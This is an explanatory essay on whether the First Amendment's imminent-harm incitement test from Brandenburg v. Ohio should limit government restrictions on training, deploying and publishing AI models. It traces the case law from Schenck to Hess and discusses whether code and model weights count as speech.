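# Imminent Harm as a Test for Restricting AI Development

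## The proposal and the background it needs

Imminence is a requirement in American free speech law. Under the incitement test the Supreme Court adopted in *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), a state may punish someone for urging others to use force or break the law only if the words are directed to producing imminent lawless action and are likely to produce it. Words that might lead to violence next year, or at some unknown time, stay legal. According to the law review article *Brandenburg in a Time of Terror*, the rule protects speech more than any earlier test did.

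Governments that worry about an AI model face a similar problem of timing. Suppose officials believe, before any harm has occurred, that a model could help someone build a biological weapon, or could act against its operators' wishes in ways that would be hard to reverse. If they restrict the model now, based on a forecast and some test results, they may shut down something harmless, but if they wait until the danger is plain, they may be too late. The US Commerce Department made such a choice in a June 2026 letter that led the AI company Anthropic to switch off two of its models. The proposal is to settle such cases roughly as speech law does, with no restriction until serious harm is both likely and imminent.

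### Where a government could step in

The core of a modern AI model is its weights, a very large set of numbers that the developer's computers adjust during training. A government could intervene during training, while the developer uses the finished model internally, when the public gets access over the internet, or when the developer publishes the weights. The evidence and available remedies differ considerably between these stages.

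During training there is no finished model to examine, so any judgment about its abilities is a forecast from smaller or earlier models. A restriction would have to limit inputs, such as the computing power a developer may use. The Scientific American opinion essay *Does the First Amendment Confer a ‘Right to Compute’?* considers a ban on training or using models beyond a certain size. The idea came from an open letter of March 2023, which called for a six-month pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4, and for a government moratorium if the laboratories would not agree to pause.

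After training a model, a company usually puts it to work for its own staff, and outsiders see little of this use. LawAI (2026), a research institute for law and AI, considers voluntary company reports insufficient. It wants mandatory incident reporting, more visibility into internal deployments and defined government powers to respond, all in place before the next major incident. Its concern matters for any rule that makes officials wait for a visible danger, because at this stage the company may be the only party able to see it.

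Most people use AI models over the internet. The company keeps the weights on its own servers, so it can log and filter requests or withdraw the model. A government order can therefore still have some effect after launch, though it can't undo what users have already done with the model's answers.

Publishing the weights removes that control. Anyone can copy them, alter the model and run it on their own machines, and ordering the developer to withdraw the weights won't recover the copies. A government that wants to prevent harm from published weights has to act before publication, which may be well before anyone has misused them.

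### Speech, conduct and the levels of scrutiny

The First Amendment to the US Constitution forbids Congress from making laws that abridge the freedom of speech, and the courts apply the same limit to the states. It restrains only governments, so a company that withdraws its own model raises no First Amendment question, but an official who orders the withdrawal may.

Under the First Amendment, "speech" includes pictures, music and other expression. Conduct that expresses nothing falls outside the amendment, and governments regulate it much more freely. In the Scientific American essay's example of a driverless car, writing the software may be partly expressive, but steering through traffic is purely functional, so the amendment doesn't apply to rules on how the car operates.

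A law that regulates conduct can also restrict speech. Colorado banned licensed counsellors from practising "conversion therapy" on minors, whether through physical treatment or conversation. In *Chiles v. Salazar* (2026) the Supreme Court held, with one justice dissenting, that the ban regulated speech when the state applied it to a counsellor who only talks with clients. *Conversion Therapy Bans, as Applied to Talk Therapy, Regulate Speech* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026) quotes the principle that a law on the content of speech does not escape searching review "just because it mostly regulates non-expressive conduct".

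Courts also distinguish between content-based laws, which target speech for what it communicates, and content-neutral ones, which have some other purpose. A city may limit the volume of all outdoor amplified music but not the volume of one genre alone. On the panel published as *AI Regulation and Free Speech* (2024), the law professor Eugene Volokh suggested that a tax on language models because they use a lot of electricity would at least have a content-neutral rationale. He had to work to find that example, and said that governments mostly want to regulate language models because they dislike what the models will produce.

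How hard a court looks at a law depends on these distinctions. The main levels of review are:

- **Strict scrutiny**, for content-based laws. The government must show that the law is the least restrictive means of achieving a compelling state interest.
- **Intermediate scrutiny**, for content-neutral laws and laws that burden speech only incidentally. The law must advance an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech, and must not burden substantially more speech than necessary.
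- **Rational-basis review**, for laws that restrict no protected speech. The law survives if any reasonably conceivable facts would justify it.

The level of scrutiny often decides the case. Courts applied all three levels to one Texas law, which required certain websites with sexual content to check that their visitors were adults. A district court applied strict scrutiny and blocked the law, partly because Texas could have encouraged parents to install filtering software instead. An appeals court applied rational-basis review and lifted the block. In *Free Speech Coalition, Inc. v. Paxton* (2025), the Supreme Court applied intermediate scrutiny, which did not require Texas to choose the least restrictive means, and upheld the law.

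None of these three formulas includes imminence. That requirement is part of the test for incitement, which is one of a few historic categories of speech, along with fraud, defamation and obscenity, that the First Amendment does not protect. Speech that falls short of the incitement test stays protected, but restrictions on it are not all automatically void. Courts would apply strict scrutiny to a content-based law, and the government could try to justify it without showing that harm was imminent. Such laws rarely survive, as LawAI observes in a commentary on a California transparency law for AI developers.

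### A claim about the Constitution and a claim about policy

Someone who says that AI restrictions should wait for imminent harm may mean that the Constitution already requires this. According to this *constitutional claim*, the First Amendment bars Congress, the states and federal agencies from restricting AI models before harm is imminent, whatever they think of the risk. Only a change in the Supreme Court's position or a constitutional amendment could lift that bar. The evidence for or against the claim is in precedent.

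The *policy claim* is that lawmakers should choose to adopt an imminence requirement because it would be a good rule. Whether it would be depends on how many harms it would let through and how many bad restrictions it would stop. Lawmakers could apply it to only some stages of development, define "imminent" to suit the technology, or repeal it if it worked badly.

Either claim could be true without the other. A court might find that training a model is not speech, and a legislature might still decide that officials should not restrict training until danger is close. Or a court might find that the First Amendment does require imminent harm before the government can restrict training, and people who think that rule reckless would have to accept it or seek a constitutional amendment.

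Montana's legislature chose to borrow a standard from speech law in its Right to Compute Act of 2025, which covers government actions that restrict the private ownership or lawful use of computing resources, including machine learning. Under Montana Code Annotated's *Right to compute* (2025), such restrictions must be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest", a test close to strict scrutiny. The companion section, *Definitions* (2025), describes a compelling interest as one of the highest order that the government cannot achieve by less restrictive means, and lists examples such as addressing fraud and protecting people from harmful deepfakes. Neither section includes an imminence requirement, so a Montana regulator could in principle justify a restriction by pointing to a grave but distant harm.

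Supporters of such laws emphasize the burden of proof. ALEC Action's *Support for New Hampshire HB 1124, Relative to the Right to Compute* argues that citizens should not have to petition an agency to establish that a technology is lawful, and that the bill would shift that burden. New Hampshire did not pass the bill, which Citizens Count's *HB 1124 (2026)* lists as sent to interim study. The Montana act offers limited protection because it is an ordinary statute, which cannot bind the federal government and which a later legislature can amend.

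### Who has come close to proposing the transfer

The economist Bryan Caplan states the constitutional claim most directly in a short essay, *LLMs and SCOTUS*. He argues that the AI industry has a defence against regulation because its main product is words, even though the Supreme Court has let government regulate the economy almost without limit since the New Deal. Since 1969 the Court has protected words with the incitement test, which is harder for the government to meet than the older clear and present danger test. The older test let the state punish speech that created a clear and present danger of a serious evil. Caplan concludes that once AI output counts as speech, "almost all regulation of AI is ipso facto illegal". He thinks even a convinced pessimist must admit that the danger from existing language models is not clear and present, "much less 'imminent'".

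Caplan ends the essay by betting that the Court will side with the government when an AI case arrives, while hoping to be wrong. The argument is therefore mostly about what consistency would require of the justices, rather than what they will do.

Caplan's essay cites three legal scholars, Volokh, Lemley and Henderson, as basically agreeing with it. A reader replied under the essay that their position is much narrower. On the reader's account, at best the *output* is speech, while rules on training data or safety testing regulate conduct. Volokh's remarks on the 2024 panel partly support the reader. Volokh thinks that the First Amendment protects AI output, but not absolutely, and that libel suits are still possible. On safety audits, though, Volokh is closer to Caplan, because the harms that such audits look for almost always come from the content of the output. The essay is also about *existing*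 models, and it leaves open what should happen when a more dangerous one is on the way, which is the harder case for any imminence rule.

Ilan Kogan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, Existential Risk, and the First Amendment*, reaches a similar conclusion by considering extinction risk. Kogan argues that the outputs of sophisticated AI systems are protected speech in many important cases, and that such systems are unlikely to present enough risk to override the Constitution. Regulators' concern about extinction is therefore "minimally actionable", in Kogan's view. Beyond this legal argument, Kogan makes the policy judgment that it is good for the First Amendment to limit regulation aimed at speculative risks.

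In December 2024, FIRE, a free speech advocacy group, compared AI to the printing press. The government can no more regulate the press than the words on the page, and FIRE wants the same standard for AI because it argues that tools for producing knowledge are legally inseparable from the knowledge. That standard would extend speech protections as a whole to AI, without singling out imminence.

Much of the legal literature concerns whether the First Amendment covers AI output at all. Peter Salib (2024) argues that it mostly does not, because a system that can produce essentially any message communicates neither its creator's thoughts nor its user's. If he is right, there is little constitutional reason to ask whether the harm from a model is imminent.

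### The argument in four premises

No one seems to have made the full case for borrowing the imminence requirement, from the nature of AI development through to a rule for officials. The reconstruction below combines the partial versions above with the other premises the conclusion would need.

1. AI development deserves protection like that of speech.
2. The reasons for demanding imminence in speech cases also hold for AI.
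3. The harms that matter would become visible in time for a government to act.
4. Officials with the power to act earlier would abuse it or misjudge the danger.

Therefore a government should not restrict the training, use or release of an AI model until serious harm is likely and imminent.

The case for premise 1 usually begins with the rights of listeners, which avoids the question of whether a machine can speak. Volokh points to *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), in which the Supreme Court struck down a federal rule that made people ask the post office for foreign communist propaganda before they could receive it. The foreign senders may have had no First Amendment rights, but the American recipients did. A person who asks a model for an argument, or for a draft to edit and post, seems in much the same position. Extending this reasoning from a model's outputs to its training takes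 a further step. The Scientific American essay supplies one in describing the case against a cap on computing, which is that if a main use of these systems is to make prose, images and music, then a cap on computation is in effect a cap on expression. Supporters of a cap would reply that it targets computation, and that any loss to artists is incidental.

Premise 2 depends on why speech law requires imminence. The usual reason is that, while there is still time, people can answer dangerous advocacy with better arguments, and the police can deal with anyone who starts to act on it. Listeners also make their own choices, so the speaker is not the only cause of what follows. Someone who defends applying the test to AI would argue similarly. A model's answer often leads to injury only if a person decides to do wrong, and the law can punish that person. Time also lets developers fix faults and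 everyone else prepare.

Premise 3 is an empirical claim, and nothing in speech law guarantees that it is true. An imminence rule can prevent a harm only if some sign of the harm appears, someone with authority notices it, and the response takes effect before the damage becomes irreversible. The time available varies with the stage of development. A company may be able to withdraw a model from its own servers within hours, but it may be unable to withdraw published weights at all.

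Premise 4 contains two worries, abuse and honest error. Volokh's examples of what a government might forbid are racist, anti-police and pro-Hamas outputs, and an official could easily cite safety while acting on dislike of a viewpoint. TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026) presents the fight over AI as being about whether government may rewrite the past and slant accounts of the present. On honest error, Gregory Dickinson's *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues against rapid lawmaking for new technologies, partly because lawmakers tend to legislate out of fear. A strict rule about timing would restrain both abusive and mistaken officials, since neither could act on a forecast alone.

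The constitutional claim depends most on premise 1, because the incitement test does not obviously apply if AI development is not speech. It also requires courts to choose that test over ordinary scrutiny. The policy claim can hold without premise 1, since a legislature may protect things that are not speech, but it then depends on the other three. Premises 3 and 4 can trade off against each other. Someone who deeply distrusts officials might accept an imminence rule while conceding that some harms would arrive without warning, so long as those harms were bearable. If the harms included the deaths of millions of people, it would take a great deal of distrust to justify waiting.

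## From clear and present danger to imminent lawless action

For much of the fifty years before *Brandenburg* (1969), a person in the United States could go to prison for advocating revolution at no particular date. The Supreme Court adopted and abandoned other rules before it settled on requiring imminent harm. The justices who decided *Brandenburg* barely explained why the harm must be imminent. Most of the reasoning comes from Justices Oliver Wendell Holmes and Louis Brandeis, who set it out decades earlier, usually in dissent.

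### Two wartime leaflets

Charles Schenck was general secretary of the Socialist Party in Philadelphia during the First World War. He and his co-defendants mailed 15,000 leaflets that called a conscript "little better than a convict". The leaflets urged readers to assert their rights but openly proposed only peaceful steps, such as a petition to repeal the draft law. A federal court convicted Schenck under the Espionage Act, which made it a crime to obstruct military recruiting, and the Supreme Court upheld the conviction.

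The clear and present danger test comes from Holmes's opinion in *Schenck v. United States* (1919). He wrote that courts should ask whether the words, in the circumstances in which they are used, create "a clear and present danger" of an evil that Congress has a right to prevent. He called this "a question of proximity and degree". He accepted that the defendants would have been within their rights in many places in ordinary times, but concluded that they were not while the country was at war.

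Holmes required little evidence of danger, though his test sounds demanding. He was satisfied that the defendants must have wanted the leaflet to have some effect, and he could think of no effect on drafted men except obstruction. He did not consider whether any conscript had refused to serve after reading it, or was about to. A week later he upheld the conviction of the Socialist leader Eugene Debs for a speech against the war. According to Milestone Documents' *Schenck v. United States*, Holmes arguably first meant his phrase as another name for the older "bad tendency" test, under which judges asked only whether speech tended to provoke illegal acts.

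Before the end of the year, Holmes wanted a stricter test. In August 1918, Jacob Abrams and other socialists had distributed leaflets in English and Yiddish against American military intervention in Russia. The leaflets told munitions workers that their bullets would kill people fighting for freedom there, and called for a general strike. A trial court sentenced Abrams to twenty years in prison. The Supreme Court upheld the conviction in *Abrams v. United States* (1919), reasoning that the defendants were accountable for the likely effects of their acts, even if their main purpose was to help the Russian Revolution.

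Holmes dissented, joined by Brandeis. He wrote that Congress may punish speech that produces, or is intended to produce, "a clear and imminent ..." some serious evil. He argued that nobody could suppose "a silly leaflet by an unknown man" posed an immediate danger to the war effort. Gillman, Graber and Whittington note in *American Constitutionalism* that many commentators believe this dissent first gave the test some force.

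The majority and the dissent in *Abrams* both claimed to be following *Schenck*. Within months of its invention, "clear and present danger" could support a twenty-year sentence or an acquittal, depending on who applied it. Even Holmes's stricter wording allowed a conviction based only on intent to bring about immediate harm, with no real prospect of success.

### The bad tendency rule

Benjamin Gitlow was business manager of *The Revolutionary Age*, a socialist paper in New York. He arranged the printing of 16,000 copies of an issue that carried the "Left Wing Manifesto", a call for mass strikes that would grow into "revolutionary mass action" and destroy parliamentary government. New York prosecuted him under a law against advocating the violent overthrow of government. The trial produced no evidence that the manifesto had any effect.

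In *Gitlow v. New York* (1925), the Supreme Court rejected Gitlow's argument that a state could punish speech only when circumstances made some serious harm likely. Justice Sanford, writing for the majority, limited the clear and present danger test to laws that prohibit acts, such as obstructing recruitment, without mentioning speech. When a prosecutor uses such a law against a speaker, the court has to decide for itself whether those particular words were dangerous. But New York's legislature had already decided that a whole class of speech was dangerous, and Sanford held that judges must give that decision "great weight". Gitlow could therefore be convicted for advocating violence in general terms, without calling for any "definite or immediate act or acts".

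Sanford compared revolutionary speech to fire. The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Gitlow v. New York (1925)* quotes his line "A single revolutionary spark may kindle a fire", and he added that the fire may smoulder for a time before it spreads. The state could therefore "suppress the threatened danger in its incipiency". The encyclopedia entry *Gitlow v. New York 268 U.S. 652 (1925)* identifies this phrase with the bad tendency test. In practice, the legislature could make one prediction about a type of speech, and nobody then had to check whether it held for the defendant.

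Holmes and Brandeis dissented again. Holmes wrote that the case would have presented a different question if New York had charged Gitlow with trying to start an uprising "at once and not at some indefinite time in the future". He thought the manifesto "had no chance of starting a present conflagration".

Two years later the Court ruled the same way in *Whitney v. California* (1927). Anita Whitney belonged to a radical group that split from the Socialist Party in 1919, and California convicted her for her work with the Communist Labor Party, according to *The First Amendment Encyclopedia*. The majority upheld the state's criminal syndicalism law, which punished advocating violence as a means of political or economic change. The majority considered such advocacy dangerous enough in itself for a state to outlaw.

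Brandeis wrote a separate opinion, which Holmes joined. He voted to uphold the conviction because Whitney had not properly raised the question of clear and present danger at her trial, but he disagreed with the majority's reasoning. He argued that when there is time for discussion, the remedy for dangerous speech is more speech, so the state may step in only when the harm is so close that discussion can't prevent it.

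The Supreme Court did not consistently apply the clear and present danger test from 1919 to 1969. The majority in *Gitlow* expressly declined to use it, and Belpedio (2009), in *Whitney v. California (1927)*, describes a Court that fluctuated between it and the bad tendency test until *Brandenburg*. Keene, in *Schenck v. United States*, nevertheless describes it as the legal standard for those fifty years.

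### Advocating a belief and advocating an act

In *Dennis v. United States* (1951) the Court upheld the convictions of the Communist Party's national leaders, using a test that weighs the gravity of the evil, discounted by its improbability, against the loss of speech. That same year the government indicted fourteen party leaders in California under the Smith Act of 1940 for conspiring to advocate the violent overthrow of the government "as speedily as circumstances would permit". A jury convicted them all, and each received five years in prison and a fine of $10,000.

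The trial judge refused to tell the jury that the advocacy must be of a kind that incites people to act. He thought it was enough that the defendants had urged violent overthrow and wanted it to happen. Justice Harlan, writing for the Supreme Court in *Yates v. United States* (1957), held that this was wrong. The Smith Act did not prohibit teaching violent overthrow as an abstract principle. To break the law, a speaker had to urge listeners to act, "now or in the future", and not just to hold a belief. The Court ordered the acquittal of five defendants and allowed the government to retry the other nine.

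*Yates* narrowed the law by separating advocacy of action from advocacy of ideas, but the phrase "now or in the future" left calls for later violence punishable. Harlan based the decision on the meaning of the statute, so the Court did not settle how much the First Amendment itself required. Even so, the First Amendment Encyclopedia reports that the decision virtually ended prosecutions of American Communists.

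### What *Brandenburg* requires

Clarence Brandenburg, a Ku Klux Klan leader in Ohio, invited a Cincinnati television reporter to film a rally at a farm. The films showed hooded figures, some armed, burning a cross. In his speech Brandenburg complained that the President, Congress and the Supreme Court were suppressing white people, and said that if this went on "there might have to be some revengeance taken". He announced a march on Congress for the Fourth of July. Ohio convicted him under a 1919 law much like the California law in *Whitney*, fined him $1,000 and sentenced him to one to ten years in prison.

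The Supreme Court freed him in *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), a short, unsigned opinion that overruled *Whitney*. Under its test, a state may punish advocacy only if it is "directed to inciting or producing imminent lawless action" and "likely to incite or produce such action". The Court did not apply this test to Brandenburg's own speech because Ohio's law was itself unconstitutional. The law punished mere advocacy without distinguishing it from incitement, and the Ohio courts had not read it more narrowly.

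The justices said that their decisions since *Whitney*, including *Yates*, had already established the rule. This understated the change, because *Brandenburg* protected calls for violence at some future date, which could still be crimes under *Yates*. The Court did not explain why it had added imminence or say how soon lawless action must be to count as imminent.

The prosecution has to prove every part of the test, and the parts fail in different ways.

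The advocacy must be *directed to* lawless action, a requirement that concerns both the speaker's aim and the content of the words. It is not enough that a listener might break the law afterward. The majority in *Abrams* had treated people as intending whatever their acts were likely to produce, but Holmes argued in dissent that someone intends a result only if that result is the aim of the act. The incitement test is closer to Holmes's view. A historian who describes a past uprising so vividly that a reader starts one has not incited anybody.

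The lawless action itself must be *imminent*, though the Court has never defined this in hours or days. The speaker's present hostility or the group's existence does not count toward imminence.

The action must also be *likely*. A man who shouts at passers-by to storm the town hall immediately, and whom everyone ignores, intends imminent lawless action but has no prospect of producing it. Under Holmes's formula in *Abrams*, his intent could have been enough to convict him, but *Brandenburg* requires both intent and likelihood.

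### "Later"

*Hess v. Indiana* (1973) best shows what imminence adds. The case began with an antiwar demonstration at Indiana University in May 1970, when between 100 and 150 demonstrators blocked a street. The sheriff and his deputies walked up the street and pushed them back to the kerbs. As the sheriff passed, Gregory Hess, who was standing off the street, said loudly either "We'll take the fucking street later" or "We'll take the fucking street again". The sheriff arrested him immediately, and the Indiana courts convicted him of disorderly conduct.

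The state courts relied on a finding that Hess intended to incite "further lawless action" by the crowd and was likely to produce it. That finding covered intent and likelihood but not imminence. The Supreme Court reversed the conviction. It held that the remark could at best be taken as advice to calm down for now, and at worst was "advocacy of illegal action at some indefinite future time", which a state may not punish. This is close to the distinction Holmes had drawn in *Gitlow* 48 years earlier, when only two justices accepted it.

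Hess's remark also did not meet the requirement that speech be directed at producing lawless action. Two witnesses said that he wasn't urging the crowd back into the street, spoke no louder than others nearby, and did not seem to be addressing anyone in particular. The Court had two grounds for its decision, so the case doesn't show how it would have treated a speaker who plainly told a particular group to retake the street the next morning.

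Justice Rehnquist, joined by two colleagues, dissented without objecting to the incitement test. He thought that a loud remark to a crowd that had just obstructed the police could reasonably mean more or less immediate action, and that an appeals court shouldn't substitute its own reading of the facts for the trial court's. Imminence is easier to judge than a general danger to the state, but the nine justices still disagreed about the timing implied by one sentence spoken minutes after a confrontation.

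### One pamphlet under three tests

Suppose that in January a group prints a pamphlet urging tenants to seize the city's empty office blocks by force the following January. The state has a law against advocating the forcible seizure of property. The table shows the likely result under each test as events develop.

| Situation | Bad tendency test | Clear and present danger test | Incitement test |
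| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A few hundred people read the pamphlet and nobody seems interested. | Punishable. The legislature has already judged this kind of advocacy dangerous. | Protected on Holmes's reading in *Abrams*, less certain on the reading in *Schenck*. | Protected. The action is neither imminent nor likely. |
| By summer thousands have joined, and the police have good evidence that many will turn up in January. | Punishable. | Could go either way. | Protected. The action is likely, but it is still months off. |
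| The following January the author tells a crowd with crowbars, outside one of the blocks, to break in now. | Punishable. | Punishable. | Punishable. |

The tests differ most in the summer. A judge applying the clear and present danger test could reason that a large, committed group is already a danger in itself, even though the break-ins are half a year away. Another could reply that nothing will happen for six months, which gives the city plenty of time to talk to its tenants. The phrase "present danger" fits both readings, because a danger can exist long before the harm does. The incitement test rules out the first reading because it requires the illegal act itself to be imminent.

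The incitement test only bars the state from treating the pamphlet itself as the crime, so the police could still act before January. If members agree on a particular break-in and start preparing for it, the state can prosecute them for conspiracy. If the author asks someone to commit a specific burglary, that is solicitation, which courts treat separately from general advocacy and which does not require the crime to be imminent.

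### Recent cases

Defendants still win under the test. In January 2026 a federal appeals court, the Fourth Circuit, threw out the remaining convictions of Ali Al-Timimi, whom a jury had found guilty over things he said just after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Wynn (2026), writing for the court, called the words inflammatory and deeply offensive, but concluded that Al-Timimi had "urged no concrete criminal plan" and had given no operational help with any particular offence, so his words were not incitement, solicitation or facilitation of a crime. By then he had spent two decades in prison or confined to his home while the case went back and forth between courts.

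The test also limits civil claims for damages. In a suit against the activist DeRay Mckesson over an assault someone else committed at a protest, the Fifth Circuit (2026) considered whether a protest leader can be liable because he was prominent, allegedly helped lead people into a road, and could have foreseen disorder. It held that the First Amendment "does not permit prominence to substitute for proof". The plaintiff must show that the defendant authorized, directed or ratified the specific wrongful act, or that his speech met the *Brandenburg* test. Foreseeable disorder is not enough, although foreseeability often counts heavily in ordinary negligence law.

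Speakers sometimes lose under *Brandenburg*. Donald Trump argued that the First Amendment protected his speech near the White House on 6 January 2021, shortly before the attack on the Capitol, and that the court should therefore dismiss claims based on it. Judge Mehta relied on *Brandenburg* to reject that argument, as The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Lee v. Trump* (2026) recounts. The ruling allows the claims to proceed but does not establish that Trump incited anyone. The attack followed the speech so closely that the speech is a much better candidate for incitement than Hess's remark about "later".

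Officials also still use "incitement" more loosely than the courts do. After the conservative activist Charlie Kirk was assassinated in 2025, Attorney General Pam Bondi suggested that the federal government might prosecute people who celebrated his killing for incitement. FIRE cites this as the kind of pressure that *Brandenburg* is meant to guard against. Celebrating a past killing is hateful, but it falls far short of meeting the test unless the speaker also calls for another one right away.

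### Why the harm has to be close

The older justification for requiring imminence is that, while time remains, there is usually a better remedy than punishment. Holmes wrote in *Abrams* that only an emergency that makes it dangerous to "leave the correction of evil counsels to time" justifies an exception to the First Amendment, and Brandeis made the same point in *Whitney*. Until someone acts on the advocacy, other people can argue back, and many would-be followers will lose interest on their own. Once a crowd is about to act, there is no time for this, and the case for force becomes much stronger.

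Holmes also favored patience because the government might be wrong about the ideas themselves. He observed that "time has upset many fighting faiths" and thought the best test of an opinion was whether it could win acceptance in competition with others. A state that suppresses a doctrine early prevents anyone from finding out whether it had merit.

This reasoning assumes that a reply will reach the people who heard the original advocacy and that they will be willing to listen. That is plausible for a pamphlet in the street but less so for a closed group whose members hear only each other. The reasoning also assumes that the harm depends on persuasion, which is one reason to doubt that it applies to every danger from an AI model.

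The record of prosecutions was another justification for a stricter test. Under the looser tests, judges and juries had to predict the effect of speech months or years ahead, and they tended to predict disaster. Abrams got twenty years for leaflets. Gitlow went to prison although nobody could point to any effect of his manifesto. After the 1951 decision against the Communist leaders, the Justice Department began 15 new prosecutions of 129 people, according to The First Amendment Encyclopedia. Murphy, in *Yates v. United States 354 U.S. 298 (1957)*, reports that it won convictions in every case that came to trial between 1951 and 1956. In the long trial record in *Yates*, the Supreme Court found at most half a dozen or so scattered incidents that could count as a call to forcible action, and most of them had nothing to do with the defendants or had happened many years before the period in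 the indictment.

In a separate opinion in *Brandenburg*, Justice Douglas wrote that the threats in the old cases were "often loud but always puny", and that only judges nervous about the status quo had made them serious. He concluded that no danger test, "strict and tight" or otherwise, belonged in First Amendment law, and Justice Black agreed. The rest of the Court kept a danger test but confined it to predictions so short-term that a court can check them against facts such as who was in the crowd, what they were carrying and whether they had started to move.

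A prosecutor could answer Douglas that the threats stayed puny because the prosecutions worked. Historians can't entirely rule that out, since nobody knows what Gitlow or the Communist leaders would have done if the state had left them alone. But the evidence at trial in *Gitlow* and *Yates* was very weak, whatever happened later. The record is good evidence that officials and juries overestimate the danger from unpopular political movements, especially in wartime or during a scare. It is less informative about predictions where officials have no political enemy to punish, or where they can test the danger directly before they act.

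## Whether speech law covers AI development, and which test would apply

Caplan's argument for a constitutional imminence rule holds only if AI development counts as speech and courts judge its dangers by the incitement test rather than another test.

A developer writes research papers and software, runs the software to train a model, keeps or publishes the weights, and sells access to the model's answers. Courts could reach a different result for each activity. They also distinguish coverage from protection. The First Amendment *covers* an activity if the government must justify restricting it in free speech terms, and *protects* the activity only if that justification fails.

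### Papers, source code and training runs

Nobody in this debate seriously doubts that research papers are speech. Training software is a harder case because programmers can read its source code, but computers also run it once other software has translated it into object code. Around 2000, three appeals courts considered whether publishing code counts as speech.

The best-known case began when Daniel Bernstein, then a doctoral student in mathematics at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program and a paper describing it. Export rules required permission, and the State Department refused it for both. In *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice* (1999), a divided panel of the Ninth Circuit ruled for Bernstein. The majority relied on evidence that cryptographers use source code much as mathematicians use equations, to state ideas exactly and let colleagues check them. The majority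 expressed no view on object code. The dissenting judge considered encryption code a building tool, even if academics might learn from reading it. The court withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, but the government settled before the rehearing (Rozenshtein 2024, *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*). The opinion is therefore not binding precedent, though other courts often cite it.

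*Junger v. Daley* (2000) concerned the same export rules and a professor who wanted to post encryption code on his website. The Sixth Circuit went further than the Ninth and held that the First Amendment protects source code generally, because programmers use it to exchange ideas about programming. It compared code to a musical score, which most people can't read but musicians can. But it chose intermediate scrutiny because the rules were aimed at what the code does. It sent the case back without deciding whether the rules passed.

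In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the defendant had posted software that unlocked copy-protected DVDs. The Second Circuit said the First Amendment never protects what a programmer communicates to a computer, sometimes protects what a program communicates to its user, and generally protects what a programmer communicates to another programmer through code. The court still upheld the ban on distributing the software, because the law applied to the software's capacity to unlock DVDs. *Intentionally Unintentional* (Atkinson, Hwang and Morrison, 2025) describes a similar result in 2022, when the D.C. Circuit accepted that readable code is expressive, applied intermediate scrutiny to the same copyright law and ruled for the government.

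Courts thus accepted programmers' argument that speech law covers code, but none of the surviving decisions struck down a restriction. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that represented Bernstein, says the case established that code is speech. Rozenshtein thinks it established only that being code does not stop something from being speech.

The Third Circuit's *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (2026) further narrowed the claim that code is speech. Defense Distributed, a Texas company, publishes files that let anyone with a 3D printer make a working plastic pistol with no serial number. In 2018 New Jersey made it a crime to distribute such files to residents who are not registered or licensed gun manufacturers. The company argued that the First Amendment protects all computer code. Judge Krause, writing for the court, agreed that code can be speech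 but held that judges can't assume that it is. Anyone claiming First Amendment coverage must show that the law burdens a use of the code that communicates ideas in a way that concerns the amendment. "Purely functional code with no expressive purpose, use, or intent" is not covered.

Krause rejected the comparison with a musical score because code often has a purely functional use and a score does not. If every program were automatically speech, a law against spreading ransomware would be suspect. Krause would instead have courts consider the technical nature of the code, how people use it, who is communicating with whom, what the code is for, and what it communicates, if anything.

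The court never applied these factors to the gun files. It upheld the dismissal because the company had listed file types without explaining what they did or expressed, and had turned down a chance to add the missing facts. According to Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026), the ruling improves technology companies' chances of winning protection for their code, but only where judges find it expressive enough. Defense Distributed (2026) has asked the Supreme Court to decide whether the First Amendment covers communicative code "without more". New Jersey filed its opposition on 25 November, according to the Supreme Court docket for *Defense Distributed v. Davenport* (2026), and the justices had not yet said whether they would take the case.

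The First Amendment would probably cover training code that researchers share and discuss, even under the Third Circuit's approach. But a company that starts a training run is mostly instructing machines, which the First Amendment does not cover under *Corley*, so a cap on computing power looks like a rule about conduct. Opponents of a cap can reply that governments have attacked the press through its materials before, as with Minnesota's special tax on ink and paper, which the Supreme Court struck down in 1983. That tax applied only to publications, however, while a general cap would apply equally to a chatbot and to a model that predicts the shapes of proteins.

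### Model weights

The weights of a large model are billions of numbers that no person wrote. Rozenshtein compares the source code for a toy model, which anyone with basic Python can follow, with the model's weights, which even an expert can't interpret. People use weights to make a computer do something. Publishing them may also teach other engineers something, but he doesn't think that is enough to make them speech. He borrows an example from the law professor Orin Kerr. The best way to explain a new padlock may be to hand one over and let the other person take it apart, but if that made the padlock speech, the First Amendment would cover every object.

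In Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*, Rozenshtein and the law professors Peter Salib and Doni Bloomfield defended SB 1047, a 2024 California bill on the safety of the largest models. The Supreme Court treats conduct as expressive when someone means to convey a particular message and an audience would probably understand it. The three argue that raw weights meet neither condition, so a rule on releasing them would concern what the weights enable, and that courts have repeatedly upheld such rules even for source code, which is much more expressive.

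*Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment* (Paradis, 2024) makes the best case on the other side. Michel Paradis, a practising lawyer who also teaches at Columbia, limits the argument to models trained on language. Paradis argues that the algorithms in these models carry out instructions, while the weights are data that represent an enormous body of speech. People choose the training text, and their choices affect the output, so a model trained only on Fox News transcripts would give starkly different answers from one trained on MSNBC. The Supreme Court said in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) that compiling other people's speech is itself expressive, even when algorithms do the sorting. To the objection that nobody can read the weights, Paradis replies that nobody can read the etchings on a CD-ROM either. Paradis concludes that laws on the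 size, development or distribution of language models should face strict scrutiny.

The comparison between model weights and a CD is weaker than it looks, because a CD plays back the recording its maker chose, whereas weights can produce endless text that nobody selected. Paradis accepts this difference but doubts that it matters under existing doctrine. The argument about curation is more persuasive, though mainly against laws that target a model's opinions. A ban on models trained on left-wing newspapers would restrict the choices Paradis describes, but a ban on releasing models able to design a pathogen would not depend on which newspapers the developer picked.

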